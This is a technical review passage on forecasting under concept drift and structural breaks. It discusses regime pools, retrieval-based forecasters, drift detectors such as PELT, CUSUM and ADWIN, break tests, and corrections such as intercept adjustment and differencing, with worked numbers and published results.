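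The deletion rule can remove a forecaster before a yearly pattern returns. A forecaster that was active for three winter months would be deleted by mid-July, four and a half months after its last prediction. Zhan and colleagues advise raising the limit for regimes that return after long intervals.

A more basic limitation is that the summary describes P(x), while drift is a change in P(y|x). When a series is predicted from its own past, a location shift soon shows up in the inputs, so the method can work. But a hot week raises average demand without changing how demand depends on temperature, and the method would miss a change in that relation if the mean and spread of the series stayed the same.

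Zhan and colleagues tested the pool on eight public series covering household electricity use, four sets of electricity-transformer readings, exchange rates, road traffic and weather. The forecasters used 60 past values to predict the next 30 or 60. Adding the pool to seven neural forecasters lowered the MSFE in 47 of 56 combinations, by 3.5% on average. It made no difference on the traffic series because it detected no shift large enough to act on. The largest reduction was 23.9%, when a convolutional network's error on exchange rates fell from 0.542 to 0.412. SegRNN, another of the seven, scored 0.295 on that series without the pool and 0.294 with it, so much of the convolutional network's gain seems to come from how poorly it forecast without the pool.

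The pool had the lowest error on six of the eight series when compared with four methods that keep updating a single model or replay stored examples. The margin was widest on exchange rates, where the other methods' errors ran from 1.13 to 3.49. But the same convolutional network scored 0.542 with none of these methods added, so the margin reflects the other methods' difficulty handling outcomes that arrive late more than it reflects the value of remembering regimes. Using a weighted mix of several forecasters instead of choosing one from the pool raised the error on most series but lowered it on traffic and weather.

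It is also unclear what pattern returned in some of these series. One of the transformer series has 14,400 readings at 15-minute intervals, which cover only 150 days, too short for a season to recur. An input window there covers only 15 hours, so its mean may well vary with the time of day. An hour-of-day predictor handles that kind of return without a pool.

*Dynamic TMoE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also adds and removes specialised sub-models when the data shift, but only during training. When the method detects a shift, it stores the internal state that governs the choice of sub-model, and it reuses that state when later inputs produce a similar one. Its average error on nine benchmarks was 10.4% lower than that of competing models, but this figure is for the whole design and does not isolate the effect of the stored states.

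### Looking up similar stretches

A forecaster who can keep the raw data does not need to sort it into regimes. *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents RAFT, a method that searches the training data for every forecast. RAFT slides a window along the series and pairs each past stretch with the values that followed it. It subtracts the last value of each stretch so that differences in level do not affect the match, then ranks the stretches by their correlation with the current input. It averages the continuations of up to 20 of the best matches, giving closer matches more weight, and a linear model combines this average with the input. RAFT repeats the search on coarser versions of the series to catch slower patterns.

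Retrieval should help most with patterns too rare for a model to learn well. Han and colleagues inserted short patterns into artificial series and varied how often each appeared in the training data. For patterns shaped like random walks, retrieval cut the error by 31.5% when the pattern had appeared once and by 16.0% when it had appeared four times. Their retrieval method, RAFT, had the lowest average error on six of ten public datasets. Other models did better on exchange rates, influenza-like illness, solar power and, narrowly, weather. The illness result is disappointing because epidemics are a standard example of regimes that return at uncertain times.

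Retrieval assumes that stretches of a series that look alike will continue alike. Zhou, Schöner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting*. For each input, they found the ten most similar past stretches and compared what followed them with what actually happened. For electricity use, the more similar the past stretch, the closer its continuation was to the outcome, with a rank correlation of 1.000. For exchange rates the correlation was 0.285, and many continuations looked little like the outcome. Two stretches of an exchange rate can look alike by chance, and then there is no reason to expect them to continue alike.

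Their own method, SARAF, adds a bonus for past stretches from the same hour, weekday or month, and picks a more varied set of stretches when the series is unstable. Its error was 3.85% lower than RAFT's on average over eight datasets. Removing the calendar bonus raised the error on all five datasets tested, by up to 2.6%, so some of the patterns that retrieval recovers return predictably with the calendar.

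Zhou and colleagues also replaced the retrieved stretches with random ones. On electricity use, retrieval cut the error from 0.163 to 0.152, while random stretches gave no gain. On exchange rates, retrieval cut the error from 0.411 to 0.394, and random stretches cut it to 0.402, about half the gain. Averaging in past continuations can apparently steady the forecast even when no earlier pattern has returned.

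*ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval to correct forecasts from models already trained on many kinds of series. One part looks up 20 similar past cases and moves the forecast towards what followed them, by an amount that depends on how well the cases match the current one and agree with each other. Another part learns from the model's past errors on the series, and a weighted average combines the two. The method reduced the error in all 45 combinations of five models and nine datasets, by 9.26% on average.

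One of those models has separate results for its two parts. On exchange rates, using older cases cut the error from 0.059 to 0.056, while the correction learned from past errors raised it to 0.070. On weather data, older cases cut the error from 0.135 to 0.131, but the error correction alone cut it to 0.122, slightly better than the 0.124 from combining the two.

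## How can a forecaster tell that the relation has shifted?

In most of the town examples, the forecaster knew that the data centre had opened. Often nobody reports such a change, and the forecaster has to infer it from the data. The forecaster can check the inputs before making the forecast, and the forecast errors once the outcome is known.

### Watching the inputs

An input-based detector compares recent values of the predictors with older ones and raises an alarm if their distributions differ, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Much of the research on it concerns classification, where, as *STUDD* (2021) points out, the true answers may come very late or never. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

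But such a detector can't find pure concept drift, in which P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. Its alarms depend only on the inputs, so if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the chance of an alarm. A detector that raises false alarms in 5% of weeks will therefore raise an alarm in 5% of the weeks after the data centre opens, however much data it has.

The same holds for anything computed from the inputs, such as the model's own forecasts or the disagreement between two models. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tracked several such measures in two domains, and pure concept drift changed none of them. This result follows from the argument above, so it confirms the reasoning but adds little independent evidence.

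Input-based detectors can find a change in the relation only when the inputs change too. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes this as an assumption that the two changes often happen together. The assumption is often reasonable in forecasting, because a shift in the target soon appears in the predictors if they include the target's past values.

Detectors that monitor the inputs can also raise an alarm when the relation hasn't changed. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) objects that they react to any change in the inputs, whether or not it makes the predictions worse. In the town, an unusually hot month would trigger an alarm, and dropping the old data would throw away observations that are still correct. An input alarm is more useful as a warning that the model is working in conditions that are rare in its training data.

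### A case: PELT on the input features

*Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* applies input monitoring to forecasting. PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, is an algorithm that divides a series into segments. It chooses the change points that minimise

total cost of the segments + β × number of change points.

For normally distributed data, the algorithm measures how poorly a segment fits by summing the squared deviations from the segment's average. The penalty β stops the algorithm from splitting the series at every small fluctuation. PELT saves time by discarding candidate dates that can't be part of the best solution.

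Suppose we run PELT on the town's 100 days of demand, with the temperature effect removed. A split after day 90 would lower the sum of squares by (90 × 10/100) × 10² = 900 MW². A common choice of penalty, 2σ² log n, is about 83 MW², so PELT would easily detect the opening. If we ran it on the temperatures instead, it would find no change.

The study runs the change-point detection algorithm PELT on the input features, discards the data before the last change point, and refits the forecasting model on the rest. The features include electricity use one hour, one day and one week earlier, and its averages over the past day and week. PELT can detect a shift in the level of electricity use because the shift appears in the inputs within an hour and is fully reflected in the weekly average after a week.

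Other changes don't show up in this way. Suppose the staff of an office building start and finish work two hours later. The building uses the same amounts of power, but two hours later, so the average of every feature stays the same, which gives PELT no basis for splitting the series. A model that relies on the hour of the day would forecast too much power in the early morning and too little in the evening.

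The study used three years of hourly data from an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and an artificial series of interest rates. It compared models fitted to all the training data with models refitted after the last change point. The models were a small neural network and Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. The table gives the average absolute error.

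| Data | Model | Fitted to all data | Refitted after last change point | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office building | Neural network | 0.244 | 0.178 | 27% |
| Office building | Lasso | 0.418 | 0.135 | 68% |
| Artificial | Neural network | 0.293 | 0.164 | 44% |
| Artificial | Lasso | 0.336 | 0.228 | 32% |

The abstract reports a 44% reduction for the neural network on the building data, but that figure belongs to the artificial data. The Lasso gains are hard to interpret because the refitted version also received additional features. The neural network's 27% gain on the building data is more informative, but the study doesn't compare that network with one fitted to, say, the latest year. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain came from detecting the change and how much from using recent data. The researchers put all of the artificial series' drift into the features, so that series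 can't show what PELT misses.

### Adding up the errors

Forecasters usually do learn the outcome, so they can watch their errors directly. The classic method is the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control. The forecaster divides each error by its usual standard deviation, z(t) = (y(t) − ŷ(t))/σ, and keeps two running sums:

U(t) = max(0, U(t−1) + z(t) − k)

L(t) = max(0, L(t−1) − z(t) − k).

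The sum U grows when forecasts are persistently too low, and the sum L grows when they are persistently too high. The forecaster raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold H. Subtracting the allowance k at every step pulls the sums back towards zero when the errors are only ordinary noise.

The best k is half of δ, the shift the forecaster most wants to catch. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood ratio between a mean of δ and a mean of zero is δ(z − δ/2) for each observation, so adding up z − δ/2 adds up the evidence for the shift. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a CUSUM with this k detects a shift of δ faster than any other CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms. The common default, k = 0.5, suits a shift of one standard deviation.

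*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with k = 0.5 and H = 5. The mean is 50 for seven observations and about 56.6 from the eighth, with σ = 5, so the shift is 1.3σ. A model that keeps forecasting 50 would produce these errors:

| Observation | Value | z | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (first after the shift) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
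| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at observation 12, the fifth after the shift. No single value is more than 3σ from 50, so a forecaster who reacted only to errors that large would have missed the shift.

CUSUM is less useful for dating the shift. The usual estimate is the first observation after the sum was last at zero. Here U had been above zero since observation 2 because of a few noisy high values, so the estimate is six observations too early. The matching estimate of the new mean, 55.2, is too low because it includes observations from before the shift.

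To find out how far back the current relation holds, a forecaster can also run the sum in reverse, starting from the latest data. *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* uses reversed CUSUMs to choose the estimation window with the lowest mean squared forecast error. In that paper, the best window depends on the size of the break, how long ago it happened and how predictable the target is. The method improved some forecasts of US stock returns.

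### Average times to an alarm

The standard measure of a CUSUM's performance is its *average run length*, the average number of observations until an alarm. This should be long when there is no shift, because any alarm is then false, and short after a shift, when it is the detection delay. The table combines figures from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, for k = 0.5 and H = 5. The last column is for a simpler rule that raises an alarm at any single error beyond 3σ.

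| Shift in the mean error | CUSUM | Single error beyond 3σ |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25σ | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5σ | 38 | 155 |
| 0.75σ | 17 | 82 |
| 1σ | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2σ | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3σ | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The data centre adds 10 MW, or 3.3σ, so CUSUM would typically detect it in two or three days. The electric cars add 0.1 MW a day and take much longer to detect. Ignoring noise, U starts to grow only after 15 days, when the shortfall passes 0.5σ, and exceeds 5 after about 32 days. By then the forecasts are 3.2 MW too low.

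An interval of 465 observations between false alarms is about 15 months with daily data and 19 days with hourly data. An analyst who monitors 100 daily series would get a false alarm every four or five days.

### Why small shifts take so long

The delay for small shifts comes mostly from the noise. The average of n errors has a standard error of σ/√n, so a shift of Δ equals two standard errors when

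n = 4 (σ/Δ)².

A shift of 1σ equals two standard errors of the average after 4 observations, a shift of 0.5σ after 16, and a shift of 0.25σ after 64. These counts are optimistic, because the observed average will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. CUSUM takes longer because it also allows for a shift starting at any time.

Fortunately, the shifts that are hard to detect are also the ones that do the least damage. With v1 observations from before the shift and v2 from after it, dropping the old data lowers the MSFE of a simple average only if

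Δ² > σ² (1/v1 + 1/v2).

With 90 old observations and a shift of 0.25σ, keeping the old data lowers the MSFE until there are about 20 new observations. After that, dropping them would lower it, but the shift reaches two standard errors only after 64 new observations. In between, the forecaster has little evidence for dropping the old data. Keeping them during this time raises the MSFE by at most 0.013σ², or about 1%.

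Longer horizons create another problem, because a forecast made h steps ahead can be scored only h steps later. Suppose the town's forecaster works seven days ahead and a 1σ shift takes ten days to detect. By then the shift has affected 16 forecasts, ten whose errors are known and six for days still to come. If the forecaster refits the model that day, they must wait a week for the first evidence of whether the new version works.

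### ADWIN

A CUSUM user has to know the usual mean and spread of the errors and choose what size of shift to look for. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, requires neither. It keeps a window of recent errors and, whenever a new one arrives, compares the averages of the older and newer parts for every way of splitting the window in two. If the averages differ by more than a threshold for any split, ADWIN drops the oldest errors and checks again. The window therefore grows while the errors are stable and shrinks after a change.

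One version of the threshold is

ε = √((2/m) s² ln(2n/δ)) + (2R/(3m)) ln(2n/δ), with m = 1/(1/n0 + 1/n1).

Here n is the length of the window, s² is the variance of the errors in it, R is the width of the range of possible errors, and δ is the upper limit on the probability of a false alarm. The method assumes that the errors are independent and that R is known, but not that the errors are normally distributed.

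This generality makes ADWIN slow to detect shifts in short records. If the town's errors can span 30 MW and δ is 0.002, ADWIN needs about 80 new days to detect the 10 MW shift when it has 90 old days, and about 40 when it has 1,000. Software versions usually use a lower threshold, so they detect shifts sooner but have a weaker guarantee against false alarms.

ADWIN and the window-doubling algorithm of Mazzetto and Upfal both compare recent data with a longer stretch of data. ADWIN compares only the average of one series, while the window-doubling algorithm compares the losses of every model under consideration.

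### Bai and Perron's test

Bai and Perron's method works on a complete record instead of a stream of errors. It fits a separate regression to each stretch between breaks and chooses the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Tests then show whether adding another break reduces that sum by more than chance would. The method resembles PELT, but its segments describe the relation between the predictors and the target, so it can detect a change in that relation even if the predictors look the same.

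Dividing the town's 900 MW² reduction from a split after day 90 by the noise variance of 9 MW² gives a test statistic of 100. For one coefficient and a known date, the 5% critical value is 3.84. If the forecaster has searched for the best date, the critical value rises to 8.85, because some split will look good by chance. The data centre's statistic of 100 is far above both values. A shift of 0.5σ on the same date would give a statistic of about 2.25, which is not significant.

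The method assumes that the relation is constant between breaks and changes abruptly. If the true change is gradual, as with the electric cars, the method approximates a slope with a series of steps. Each stretch must also have a minimum length, often 15% of the sample. With that minimum, the test can't consider a break after day 90 until day 106, more than two weeks after the data centre opened. The 5% error rate applies to a single test, so a forecaster who repeats the test every morning will eventually get a false alarm. CUSUM designers therefore use the average time between false alarms instead.

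### What sets off false alarms

The published run lengths assume independent, normal errors with a known mean and standard deviation. Real forecast errors depart from this in several ways.

The forecaster has to estimate the model, so its average error is rarely zero. With 90 days of data, the town's forecaster would typically misjudge the level by about 0.1σ. JMP gives an average run length of 349 for a shift of that size, compared with 465 for no shift, so false alarms become about a third more frequent.

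Autocorrelated errors are a bigger problem. When each error tends to resemble the one before it, runs of large errors are common and look like a shift. With a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive errors, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as CUSUM assumes. By a rough calculation, this cuts the time between false alarms from 465 observations to a few dozen.

Forecasts several steps ahead have autocorrelated errors even when the model is correct. If the level of a series moves in random daily steps, a seven-day-ahead error is the sum of seven steps, and the next day's error includes six of the same steps. The simplest remedy, even for a forecaster who needs next week's values, is to monitor the one-step errors, which are uncorrelated if the model is correct.

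A single outlier can also set off an alarm. An error of 6σ on the day of a power cut adds 5.5 to one of the sums, which is above the threshold of 5. The forecaster can cap each z, for example at 2.5, so that no day adds more than 2 and an alarm takes at least three days. With this cap, detecting the data centre would also take at least three days.

The last problem is a change in the noise. If σ doubles, a CUSUM that still uses the old σ will raise an alarm about every 14 observations, although the average error is still zero. Strictly speaking, this is concept drift, because the spread of the target given the predictors has changed. But the old data still give the right average, and dropping them makes the forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann found in the simulation where only the noise changed. Before acting on an alarm, a forecaster should check whether the errors mostly have the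 same sign or have only become larger.

### Is the break large enough to matter?

All these tests are designed to detect whether something has changed, but it is more useful for a forecaster to know whether the change is large enough that ignoring it makes forecasts worse. James Stock and Mark Watson found in 1996 that many US economic series contain breaks but that modelling them hardly improved the forecasts. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) explains that a break must be very large before modelling it improves forecasts.

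In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) developed a formal test of whether a model fitted only to the data after a break forecasts better than one fitted to all the data. For a simple average, the two have the same MSFE when the shift equals one standard error of the difference between the old and new averages, as the formula for dropping old data implies. The test therefore starts by assuming a shift of this size, rather than no shift as in an ordinary test, and rejects that assumption only if the data show a larger one. If the break date is known, the 5% critical value is 7.00 instead of 3.84, so the estimated shift has to be about 2.6 standard errors instead of 2.

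The test also weights the changes in the coefficients by the predictors' values for the day being forecast, so in the example of the tilted relation, the break matters at 30 °C but not at 20 °C.

The break-even shift is larger if the forecaster has to estimate the date of the break. In Boot and Pick's simulations, it is 3.0 standard errors for a break 15% of the way into the sample and falls to 1.2 for one 85% of the way in. With 100 daily observations, those are shifts of about 0.84σ after day 15 and 0.33σ after day 85.

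The difference comes from errors in the estimated break date. The search excludes both ends of the sample, so the estimate for an early break tends to be too late, and the forecaster discards good data. For a late break, the estimate tends to be too early, so the sample includes a few old observations, which do little harm and may reduce the noise.

Like other break tests, this one is less reliable when each value depends strongly on the last. With a coefficient of 0.9 and 120 observations, versions of the test that should falsely detect a break 5% of the time did so up to 12% of the time. With 480 observations, they did so at most 7% of the time.

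Boot and Pick then applied the test to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, using rolling windows of 120 months and forecasts from 1970 to 2015. They compared it with Donald Andrews's standard test for any break.

| | One past value as predictor | Six past values as predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with a break, standard test | 21.9% | 11.4% |
| Windows with a break, Boot and Pick's test | 10.2% | 3.7% |
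| Reduction in MSFE from using their test | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The reductions are averages over the cases where at least one test found a break. They were largest for interest rates (12%) and exchange rates (15%). After 2010 the standard test kept finding many breaks, while Boot and Pick's test found far fewer. Boot and Pick attribute this to the position of the breaks, since a break early in the window matters less for the forecast.

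These gains show that reacting to fewer breaks works better than reacting to more, but they don't show that reacting is better than always using all the data or continuously discounting old data. The wider evidence on that is mixed. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared many break models on 60 economic series and found that none was consistently the best and that simple rolling windows often did well.

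## Which simple corrections restore accuracy after a shift?

A forecaster can also leave a fitted model unchanged and adjust its forecasts. Suppose the old line for the hypothetical town, 100 + 2 × temperature, predicts 140 MW for the day the data centre opens, and demand turns out to be 151 MW. The forecaster computes the next day's forecast from the same line and adds 11 MW, an adjustment called *intercept correction*. The forecaster doesn't have to test for a shift or decide what to do with old data.

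### Adding back the last error

The added 11 MW consists of the 10 MW shift and 1 MW of that day's noise, and the noise is the price of the method. The earlier autoregressive example gives its size. There y(t) = c + 0.8 y(t−1) + noise, and c rises from 2 to 3, so the old model's one-step forecasts are 1 too low on average. Its error at time T is 1 + ε(T), where ε is the noise. If the forecaster adds this to the next forecast, the next error is

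(1 + ε(T+1)) − (1 + ε(T)) = ε(T+1) − ε(T).

Correcting the forecast by the last error removes the bias but doubles the noise variance to 2σ². Without the correction, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) after a shift of size 1 is 1 + σ². The correction therefore reduces the MSFE only if the shift is larger than σ.

Averaging the last m errors reduces the added noise from σ² to σ²/m, so the correction lowers the MSFE for any shift larger than σ/√m. But it takes m periods after the shift to take full effect. The table gives the town's MSFE in MW², assuming σ is 3 MW and the old line is known exactly.

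| Errors observed since the opening | No correction | Last error | Mean of last 5 | Mean of last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the opening | 9 | 18 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 109 | 118 | 110.8 | 109.9 |
| 1 | 109 | 18 | 74.8 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 109 | 18 | 26.8 | 58.9 |
| 5 | 109 | 18 | 10.8 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 109 | 18 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

No correction helps with the first forecast after the opening. After that, adjusting each forecast by the previous error reduces the squared error by 91 MW² a day, but the same adjustment increases it by 9 MW² on every ordinary day.

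The forecaster can also add back only a fraction k of the last error. With a bias of B, the MSFE is then

σ²(1 + k²) + (1 − k)²B²,

which is smallest at k = B²/(B² + σ²). If the shift equals σ, adding back half the error gives an MSFE of 1.5σ², while adding back all of it or none gives 2σ². Half a correction is the same as averaging the corrected and uncorrected forecasts, and it costs only 0.25σ² when nothing has shifted. This fits a simulation result that Castle and Hendry report. Averaging the forecasts of an econometric model, a device that adapts quickly and a simple autoregression often came close to the lowest MSFE one step ahead.

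If the forecaster knows when the data centre opened, the natural correction is the mean of all errors since then. This method stops using the old data to estimate the level of demand but still uses them to estimate the effect of temperature. Ten days after the opening, the correction adds 0.10σ² to the MSFE, whereas refitting both the intercept and the slope to the ten new days would add about 0.26σ².

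### Where the correction goes wrong

A one-off event can distort the correction. If a power cut lowers demand by 20 MW for a day, a forecaster who adds back the last error will be 20 MW too low the next day. Adding back the mean of the last five errors makes the forecast 4 MW too low for five days, while the median of five barely changes. Data errors have a similar effect. If the statistical office reports GDP growth too low and revises it later, the correction carries the mistake into the next forecast. *Robust approaches to forecasting* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2015) derives how measurement errors, one-off impulses and location shifts affect such methods.

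Intercept correction also assumes that tomorrow's error will be about the same as today's. In the tilted relation, demand changes from 100 + 2 × temperature to 80 + 3 × temperature, so the old line's error is the temperature minus 20. If today is 22 °C and tomorrow is 17 °C, the uncorrected forecast is 3 MW too high and the corrected one is 5 MW too high. In a heatwave, with 30 °C today and 31 °C tomorrow, the correction reduces the error from 11 MW to 1 MW. Ignoring noise, it helps on average if the correlation between one day's temperature and the next is above 0.5, which is usually the case.

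For forecasts several steps ahead, the forecaster has to apply the correction at every step. In the autoregressive example, the old model's forecast is too low by 5(1 − 0.8^h) at horizon h. Adding 1 to the intercept at each step removes this whole bias, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … over h steps equals 5(1 − 0.8^h), whereas adding 1 only to the final forecast removes just a fifth of the eventual shift. But the noise in the correction grows by the same factor. Ten steps ahead, correcting by a single error adds almost 20σ² to the MSFE, compared with an unavoidable variance of about 2.7σ². The break-even shift is still σ, but an unnecessary correction adds much more error at long horizons.

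### Differencing

*Differencing* means forecasting the change in the target instead of its level. Subtracting the old model's equation for one period from its equation for the next removes the constant c and leaves the forecast

ŷ(T+1) = y(T) + 0.8 (y(T) − y(T−1)).

A shift in c can't bias this forecast for long, because c is no longer in it. It is also exactly the forecast that correcting by the last error gives, since

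c + 0.8 y(T) + [y(T) − c − 0.8 y(T−1)]

simplifies to the same expression. The two methods therefore have the same benefit and the same cost. In the town, the differenced forecast is today's demand plus 2 MW for each degree by which tomorrow will be warmer.

Castle and Hendry explain that differencing turns a location shift into a single spike, so the forecasts miss once and then recover. It turns a break in a trend into a location shift. With the electric cars, which add 0.1 MW a day, the differenced forecast stays 0.1 MW too low, while the old line falls further behind every day.

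Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, show that differencing also helps when the coefficient on the past value changes, even if the forecaster keeps the old coefficient. In one of their examples, the constant is 10 and the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which lowers the mean of the series from 50 to about 17. By their formulas, the average errors in the first four forecasts after the change are −20, +8, +3.2 and +1.3 for the differenced model, compared with −20, −12, −8.8 and −7.5 for the original model.

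They then simulated such a series, with the coefficient returning to 0.8 after five periods. Over ten forecasts, the typical error (the square root of the MSFE) was 6.6 for the original model and 5.5 for the differenced one. Excluding the first forecast, which was far off for both models, the errors were 3.8 and 2.0.

When nothing shifted, differencing raised the typical error by 15%, from 0.87 to 1.0. The true increase is probably larger, because differencing doubles the noise variance, which should raise the typical error by 41%. The 15% comes from ten forecasts in one simulated series.

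### UK GDP in the financial crisis and the pandemic

Hendry and Mizon applied the method to the 2008 recession. They fitted an autoregression to UK GDP growth from 1989 to the end of 2007. Leaving out an adjustment for one unusual quarter in 1990, the forecast was

growth = 0.012 + 0.537 × previous growth,

which pulls every forecast towards a mean of about 2.6% a year. Their differenced version forecasts the previous growth rate plus half of its latest change. Over the first five quarters of 2008 and 2009, the typical error was 0.122 for the autoregression and 0.062 for the differenced version.

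The ratio of the errors is more trustworthy than their absolute sizes. GDP fell at an annual rate of about 9% at worst, so a typical error of 0.122, or 12 percentage points, seems too large for this series. The halving of the error is consistent with Castle and Hendry's comparison for 2008 to 2012, in which a similar device had a much smaller bias and mean squared forecast error than a conventional method.

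The differenced version would have been less accurate than the autoregression before the crisis. Over the years used for fitting, its residual standard deviation was 0.021, compared with 0.013 for the autoregression, so its average squared error was about 2.6 times as large. It would not have forecast the recession either. Hendry and Mizon note that a forecast for the whole period made at the end of 2007 would have looked much the same with either method.

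Differencing would have done less well in the 2020 lockdowns, because the shock was short. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) fitted an autoregression to monthly UK GDP with separate terms for three months. The terms show that GDP fell below what the model would otherwise have implied by 0.073 in March 2020, 0.237 in April and 0.058 in May, in logarithms. Adding back the last error would have cut the April miss from 0.237 to 0.164. But the May forecast would have been 0.179 too low instead of 0.058 too high, and the June forecast would have been about 0.058 too low because of the correction alone. By this rough calculation, the total squared error over the four months is about the same with and without the correction.

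Modelling the lockdowns in more detail made later forecasts worse. The same researchers fitted a plain autoregression to data from January 2019 to December 2020 and forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The model fitted 2020 very poorly but forecast well. An automatic search then added seven terms for unusual months and shifts in level, and the new model fitted 2020 closely but forecast far worse. The forecasts improved only after the researchers replaced the seven terms with two or three for single months. The lockdown months were closer to outliers than to a new regime, and the researchers conclude that such cases can require judgement.

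Including old shifts in a model can also make its forecasts worse. Castle, Doornik and Hendry also forecast UK wage growth from 2010 to 2018 with a model fitted to data from 1862 to 2009. The typical error was 1.89 percentage points when they ignored past shifts and 3.36 when they included the shifts in level that the search found. Allowing some of those shifts to change the effect of past inflation reduced the error to 2.59, which was still worse than ignoring them. A similar change to the unemployment model, letting the effect of past unemployment differ after 1974, cut the typical error from 0.65 to 0.40 points, compared with 0.67 for the model without any shifts.

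### Should a forecaster wait for an alarm?

Intercept correction and differencing operate whether or not a shift has occurred. The alternative is to use all the data until a test detects a shift. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) compares the two approaches.

Their monitoring method adds up forecast errors as a CUSUM does, with thresholds that allow for repeated testing. After an alarm, the forecaster waits five periods for new data and then shifts weight gradually from a model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to data since the alarm. The methods that always adapt were

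- a rolling window of the latest observations
- an average of forecasts from every possible window
- exponential discounting, either slow (5% weight on the newest observation) or fast (the average of forecasts with 10, 20 and 30%).

In one set of simulations, the intercept of an autoregression shifted at period 110, and the forecasts ran from period 100 to 150. The table shows each method's typical error divided by that of a model fitted to all the data. The noise standard deviation is presumably 1, as in the other simulations from the same study. The monitoring method shifts its weight within 20 periods.

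| Intercept moves from 0 to | Monitoring | Average over windows | Last 20 observations | Slow discount | Fast discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shift) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Monitoring never did worse than using all the data, but it gained little even after large shifts. Delay must explain much of this, because only 40 forecasts followed the shift, and the method first had to raise an alarm, then wait, then phase in the new model.

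Fast discounting was the riskiest method here, but it did very well in a simpler setting where the forecaster estimated only a level, which shifted often. With a shift every ten periods on average, each of up to 1 in either direction, it cut the typical error by 62%, against 40% for averaging over windows. This is probably because fast discounting relies on only a few recent observations, which are enough to estimate a level but not a coefficient on the past value as well.

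Eklund and colleagues then forecast 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series, again comparing each method with an autoregression fitted to all the data. The figures are averages across series.

| Series and forecast period | Monitoring | Average over windows | Last 40 quarters | Slow discount | Fast discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.978 | 0.918 | 0.957 | 0.925 | 1.054 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.925 | 0.914 | 1.029 |
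| US, 1975–1986 | 1.011 | 1.032 | 1.033 | 1.043 | 1.221 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 1.145 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 0.952 | 1.002 | 0.984 | 1.307 |

Monitoring reduced the typical error by at most 3% on average, and averaging over windows reduced it by up to 10%. The difference between the countries matches the number of shifts. Bai and Perron's test found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones. A few series with very large gains also lower the average UK error. The median UK series gained about 5% from averaging over windows and nothing from monitoring.

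Monitoring was safer, though. It increased the error on any UK series by at most 5%, while averaging over windows increased it by up to 30%. A forecaster responsible for one important series might reasonably prefer monitoring.

The forecasts stop in mid-2008, just before the kind of shift where adapting would help most. Bank Underground's *Forecasting GDP in the presence of breaks* (2015) covers the years that followed. Its estimates imply that GDP forecasts should have given older data little or no weight during the crisis and some weight again from about 2011, so no fixed rate of discounting would have been right throughout.

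### Weighting an old model against a new one

A forecaster can also keep one model for stable periods and another for the period after a shift, and weight each by its recent errors. Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023) tested two such schemes in *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*. Both combine a model fitted to all the data with one fitted to the last 200 observations.

Their "error contribution weighting" uses only the latest error of each model. The weight on the recent-data model is

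(all-data error)² / [(all-data error)² + (recent-data error)²].

If the recent-data model missed by 1 and the all-data model by 3, the weights for the next forecast are 0.9 and 0.1. Misses of 0.1 and 0.3 would give the same weights, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The weights therefore vary a lot even when the series hasn't shifted.

"Gradient descent weighting" changes the weights more slowly. Both weights start at 0.5, and after each outcome the scheme moves them a small step in the direction that would have reduced the last squared error. The step should be proportional to the signed error of the combined forecast. The published formula uses the squared error instead, which would raise the weights on positive forecasts even when the combined forecast was too high. The code that produced the results may differ from the formula.

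Liu and colleagues used artificial data because they knew of no public data with enough clear examples of each type of drift. For each of three types, they generated 2,000 series of 2,000 observations, each made by joining two simulated series. In sudden drift, the second series replaced the first at a random date. In incremental drift, it replaced the first by steady blending, and in gradual drift, by appearing more and more often.

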